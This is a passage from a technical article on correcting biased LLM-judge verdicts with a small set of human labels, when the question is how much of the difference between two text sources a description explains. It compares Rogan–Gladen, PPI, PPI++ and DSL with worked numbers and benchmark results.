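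Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the labels between the two types of text:

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1 ÷ p − 1) × √(false-positive rate ÷ miss rate)

For A, this gives 107 texts that don't mention family and 93 that do. A random sample would give 120 and 80, so using the formula would hardly change the margin. The formula also requires choosing texts by their true labels, which nobody knows beforehand. It is more useful for choosing from texts that people have already labelled.

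### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far off the judge's yes rate is on the labelled texts, then subtracts that error from the yes rate on all texts:

corrected rate = judged rate − average of (verdict − human label) over the labelled texts

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. On A's 200 labelled texts, the judge has 12 false alarms and 16 misses, so its average error is (12 − 16) ÷ 200 = −0.02 and the corrected rate is 0.38 + 0.02 = 0.40. On B, the average error is (16 − 8) ÷ 200 = +0.04 and the corrected rate is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. The corrected gap is 0.14 − (−0.02 − 0.04) = 0.20.

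PPI is right on average whatever causes the judge's errors, provided the labelled texts are a random sample of each source. For the worthless description that got a false share of 24% because the judge was less specific on A, the judge's average error is +0.16 on A and +0.04 on B. PPI subtracts the difference, 0.12, which removes the false gap. Shared Rogan–Gladen, using B's error rates for both sources, would instead divide the false gap by 0.70 and raise the share to 34%.

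PPI has a weakness, though. As *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) points out, it removes the bias but doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the verdicts count:

corrected rate = human rate on labelled texts + λ × (judged rate on all texts − judged rate on labelled texts)

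A λ of 1 gives PPI, and a λ of 0 gives the human labels alone. Suppose A's labelled sample contains too many family texts. People find family in 43% of the sample, while the judge marks family in 42% of the sample and 38% of all A's texts. The 4-point gap between the judge's two rates shows that the sample is unusual. With λ = 0.71, the corrected rate is 0.43 − 0.71 × 0.04 = 0.40.

The researcher estimates the best λ from the data. With very many verdicts, the best λ is J × r(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − p)], which is 0.71 for A and 0.61 for B. If J = 0, this formula gives λ = 0, so the judge's verdicts get no weight.

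In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. They also proved that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen with the same labels, unless the judge is perfect.

The weight matters most for rare behaviours. If a description holds for 2% of a source's texts and the judge has its usual error rates, plain PPI gives a margin of error more than twice as wide as the one from the human labels alone. PPI++ gives a margin about 5% narrower than the one from the human labels alone.

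### Labelling some texts more often than others

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets the researcher label some kinds of text more heavily. It is the method that Chew and Williams extended to expert reviews. It has four steps:

1. Choose texts for labelling at random, with a known probability for each. The probability can depend on the verdict or the source, but it must never be zero.
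2. Divide all the texts into groups, for example five. For each group, train a model on the labelled texts in the other groups to predict the human label from the verdict and other known features.
3. Give every labelled text the value prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of labelling, and every other text its prediction.
4. Subtract B's average value from A's to get the corrected gap.

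A poor prediction model doesn't bias the result in large samples, because the second term in step 3 corrects the average. If the verdict is the only feature and every text has the same chance of being labelled, DSL is about as precise as PPI++.

Unequal labelling helps most with rare behaviours. In the 2% example, the judge flags 11% of the texts, which include most of the true cases. Assigning 40% of the human labels to these texts makes the margin of error about 29% narrower than human labels on randomly chosen texts alone would, compared with 5% for PPI++.

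Adding features to the prediction model can also narrow the margin of error, but often only slightly. For the judge that overreacts to numbered lists, adding a feature that marks which texts contain a list would narrow the margin on the "mentions family" gap only from ±0.071 to ±0.068.

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In one task, detecting misinformation, the language model was right 78% of the time. Intervals based on its labels alone contained the true rate in fewer than 1% of trials, while DSL's intervals contained it in 96%. With 100 human labels, DSL's typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points.

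### How precise each method is

With 200 labels per source, very many verdicts and a total discrepancy of exactly 0.50, the 95% margins for "mentions family" are:

| Method | Margin on the gap | Margin on the share | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.088 | ±18 points | 22–58% |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | ±0.093 | ±19 points | 21–59% |
| PPI | ±0.070 | ±14 points | 26–54% |
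| PPI++ | ±0.064 | ±13 points | 27–53% |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | ±0.023 | ±5 points | 35–45% |

Separate Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse than using the human labels alone, because the squared correlation between verdicts and true labels, ρ², is 0.50 in A and 0.43 in B. Compared with human labels alone, PPI++ multiplies each source's variance by 1 − ρ², while separate Rogan–Gladen multiplies it by 1 ÷ ρ² − 1, which is an improvement only if ρ² is above one half.

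Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, J must be above about 0.71 even in the most favourable case, where half the true labels are yes. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

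PPI++ always helps in large samples, but only up to a limit. In the running example, it makes 200 labels per source as informative as about 380, and more verdicts wouldn't improve on that because the example already assumes an unlimited supply of them.

With a poor judge, even PPI++ may give wider intervals than the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. J was between 0.14 and 0.46, and each estimate used 41 to 49 human labels. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The standard formula would have given intervals no wider than 0.26 from the human labels alone.

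A correction can also make the estimate less accurate when labels are scarce. In the running example, the uncorrected gap is 0.06 too low. With fewer than about 60 labels per source, the noise in a PPI++ estimate would typically be larger than the error it removes. But knowing that the uncorrected error is only 0.06 requires knowing the true gap.

### What the narrowest margin assumes

Shared Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge errs equally often on both sources, so it uses the labels only to estimate J. This makes its margin of error about a third as wide as that of PPI++. If the assumption is false, the estimate is biased, and the margin of error doesn't account for that bias.

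Fiedler gives the bias when B's error rates stand in for A's:

bias = [ r_A × (sens_A − sens_B) − (1 − r_A) × (spec_A − spec_B) ] ÷ J_B

Suppose the judge's false-positive rate is 0.15 on A and 0.10 on B. The bias is 0.60 × 0.05 ÷ 0.70 = 0.043, so the gap appears to be 0.243 and the share 49%. Pooling the labels from both sources makes the estimate slightly worse, raising the apparent gap to 0.25. The interval would then typically run from 0.22 to 0.28, which excludes the true gap of 0.20.

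Like a smaller spot check, the 400 labels would probably not reveal the problem, because a significance test would detect a difference of 0.05 between the false-positive rates only about a quarter of the time. A researcher who finds no significant difference and reports a margin of ±0.023 is claiming more precision than the labels support.

### A correction that made the answer worse

Fiedler's results on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro show how badly a shared correction can fail. In biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge Mistral Large scored Gemma 0.127 lower than Qwen. The judge rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Its J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

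For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels from Qwen's answers only, as a company might if Qwen were its existing model. Dividing −0.127 by Qwen's J gives about −0.33, which matches the reported estimate of −0.330 (95% interval −0.493 to −0.194). The correction more than doubled an error that was already in the wrong direction, and the interval did not reveal the problem.

Separate Rogan–Gladen gave an estimate of −0.002, but its interval was wide, from −0.635 to +0.528, because the method divides Gemma's rate by a J close to zero. PPI++ gave +0.149, which was in the right direction but overshot, and its interval, from +0.059 to +0.237, just misses the true value.

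The overshoot probably came from the labelled questions. PPI++ gives little weight to verdicts with a low J, so it relies mostly on the labels, and using a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave almost the same estimate, +0.137. If Gemma 3 by chance did unusually well on the labelled questions, both estimates would be too high. But doubling the number of labels barely changed the estimates and narrowed the intervals, so that both clearly excluded the true value. Chance could therefore explain the overshoot only if the split was very unlucky.

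Mistral Large's results in all four subjects, as Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, were:

| Subject | J (Gemma, Qwen) | True gap | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09, 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Mathematics | 0.40, 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Engineering | 0.34, 0.45 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |
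| Law | 0.14, 0.18 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected gap in every subject, with both judges. PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction and was closer than the uncorrected gap in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the judge's errors on the two models almost cancelled by chance. Separate Rogan–Gladen used twice as many labels and still gave very wide intervals.

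Mathematics is the more worrying case because the shared correction looked safe there. J was moderate for both models, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet the two models were practically tied, and the shared correction still produced an interval that excluded zero, from −0.156 to −0.030.

### Why researchers recommend different corrections

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen, while Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++. Their mathematics is compatible, but they disagree about what is likely to stay the same between the labelled texts and the texts under study.

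Lee and colleagues consider a researcher who labels one set of texts and reuses the labels later, when the true rate may have changed. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the evaluated texts and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled texts. Rogan–Gladen remained correct on average, but PPI did not.

In the running example, suppose people have labelled only B's texts. Rogan–Gladen with B's error rates still gives the correct 40% for A. PPI would subtract B's average error of 0.04 from both judged rates, leaving the gap at its uncorrected value of 0.14. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can use labels from another model correctly only if λ is 1 ÷ J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

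Chen and colleagues assume instead that the labelled texts are a random sample of the texts under study, and leave the case where the two sets differ to future work. Under their assumption, Rogan–Gladen's robustness is unnecessary, so its extra noise brings no benefit.

For an explained share, the researcher usually has all the texts from both sources and can label a random sample from each, which satisfies the assumption behind PPI++ and DSL. The shared correction assumes equal error rates, which nothing guarantees. If two models differ enough to be worth comparing, their texts probably also differ in length, tone or formatting. Fiedler's advice to use PPI++ with labels from each model therefore seems right, even though it requires labelling texts from every new model. The shared correction is defensible when new labels are impossible, but its margin of error then depends on equal error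 rates, and the researcher should state that assumption alongside it.

As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and then combining the results. For the judge that over-reacts to lists, we could group texts by whether they contain a list. Each group's error rates would then be the same in both sources, so the shared correction would work again. But this requires knowing which features of a text cause the judge's errors.

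### A test of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions about differences between groups. They chose texts for humans to label at random, by how unsure the language model said it was, or by predicted error. They then used the human labels alone, replaced the model's labels with human ones where available, or applied a correction. The corrections were DSL and confidence-driven inference. Confidence-driven inference collects human labels for more of the texts where the model is likely to be wrong and, like PPI++, adjusts how much the model's labels count. The methods that used a language model's labels also varied in how they chose the model.

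Without a correction, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference came out as significant, when the rate should have been 5%. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did little to lower this false positive rate. Confidence-driven inference brought it down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it substantially. Using 100 human labels alone gave a rate of about 10%. But the corrections also increased the share of real differences that were missed, by up to 60 percentage points.

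With 1,000 labels, using the human labels alone gave the best trade-off between false positives and missed differences at every significance threshold. It cut the overall rate of wrong conclusions to about 20%, from 31% for the best language models without correction. The researchers' method of picking texts made little difference. Choosing the language model that did best on the labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points.

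In theory, a well-tuned correction is at least as precise as the labels alone when samples are large. These results seem to contradict that, but with 100 labels DSL has to train its prediction model on very little data. The language models, none newer than early 2025, were also weak on many of the tasks, so a correction had little to gain from using them. A better judge could still give the correction a real advantage.

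The test also counts errors in a way that disadvantages corrections when the goal is to estimate an explained share. It counts a corrected analysis as missing a difference when the interval includes zero. That is a wrong answer in a significance test, but if the true share is 15%, an interval from 0% to 30% is correct, though vague, and more useful than a precise figure that is wrong. Baumann and colleagues' advice to collect as many human labels as possible still applies, because every correction depends on them.

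### Correcting the share of a set

To correct the share that a set of descriptions explains, the researcher needs texts that people have labelled for every description in the set. If they label 200 texts for "mentions family" and a different 200 for "is a poem", the researcher can't tell how often the two occur together. Labellers can do one description at a time, as long as they all label the same texts. At the prices Zhong and colleagues paid in 2023, labelling 200 texts per source for ten descriptions would cost about $1,500.

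The Rogan–Gladen correction extends in principle to several descriptions. Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table of how often the judge assigns items from each true category to each possible category, then invert the table. In a simulation with six categories and 200 labels, the judge put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that truly had 250, and the correction reduced this count to 265. The estimate's standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8. But ten yes-or-no descriptions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so the table would have over a million entries, far too many to estimate.

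PPI++ can correct the frequency of each pattern directly. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* advises using the same λ for every category, because the frequencies must add up to 100%. With ten descriptions, though, most patterns would appear in the labelled sample at most once.

A simpler way is to turn the whole set into one yes-or-no property. The researcher trains a classifier on separate texts to guess A or B from the answers to all the descriptions, then fixes its rule. The rule gives one guess for each text from the judge's verdicts and another from people's labels. PPI++ can then use the first guess in place of the verdict and the second in place of the human label. The result slightly understates the set's share if the fixed rule isn't the best one for the true labels.

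For the two paraphrases "mentions family" and "refers to relatives", with the rule "guess A if either answer is yes", the gap is 0.154 on the judge's verdicts, which is an explained share of 30.8%. On human labels, the gap is 0.20, because people give the same answer for both descriptions. The corrected share is 40%, the same as for one description, so the second no longer appears to add anything.

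For a measure that isn't a simple average, Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, offers a method that works with almost any estimate:

corrected estimate = estimate from verdicts on unlabelled texts + estimate from human labels − estimate from verdicts on labelled texts

The researcher repeatedly draws new samples from the labelled and unlabelled texts, with replacement, and recalculates the expression each time. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A weight λ on the two terms that use verdicts works as it does in PPI++. Zrnic tested the method on the correlation between age and income in US census data, with a model's predictions in place of most of the incomes. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals that treated the predictions as real data never contained it.

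Each draw has to keep related data together. If both models answered the same prompts, the researcher should resample prompts, each with both answers and all their verdicts and labels, instead of single texts.

### Uncertainty in the total discrepancy

The denominator of the share is also an estimate. If the best classifier is right on 75% of 1,000 new texts, the total discrepancy is 0.50 ± 0.054. When the gap and the total come from separate texts, their relative margins combine approximately as

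(margin of share ÷ share)² = (margin of gap ÷ gap)² + (margin of total ÷ total)²

This widens the PPI++ margin on the share only slightly, from ±12.7 to ±13.5 points, because the gap is by far the noisier of the two. The shared Rogan–Gladen margin grows more, from ±4.6 to ±6.3 points.

When the same texts supply both numbers, the bootstrap should recalculate the total in every draw by rescoring the classifier's existing predictions. Retraining the classifier on each draw can inflate the total, because drawing with replacement duplicates texts, and copies of the same text may end up in both the training and test data.

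Bootstrapping cannot detect whether the classifier is weaker than the best possible one, because every draw has the same weakness. If the classifier is weaker, the corrected share will still be too high, and more human labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.
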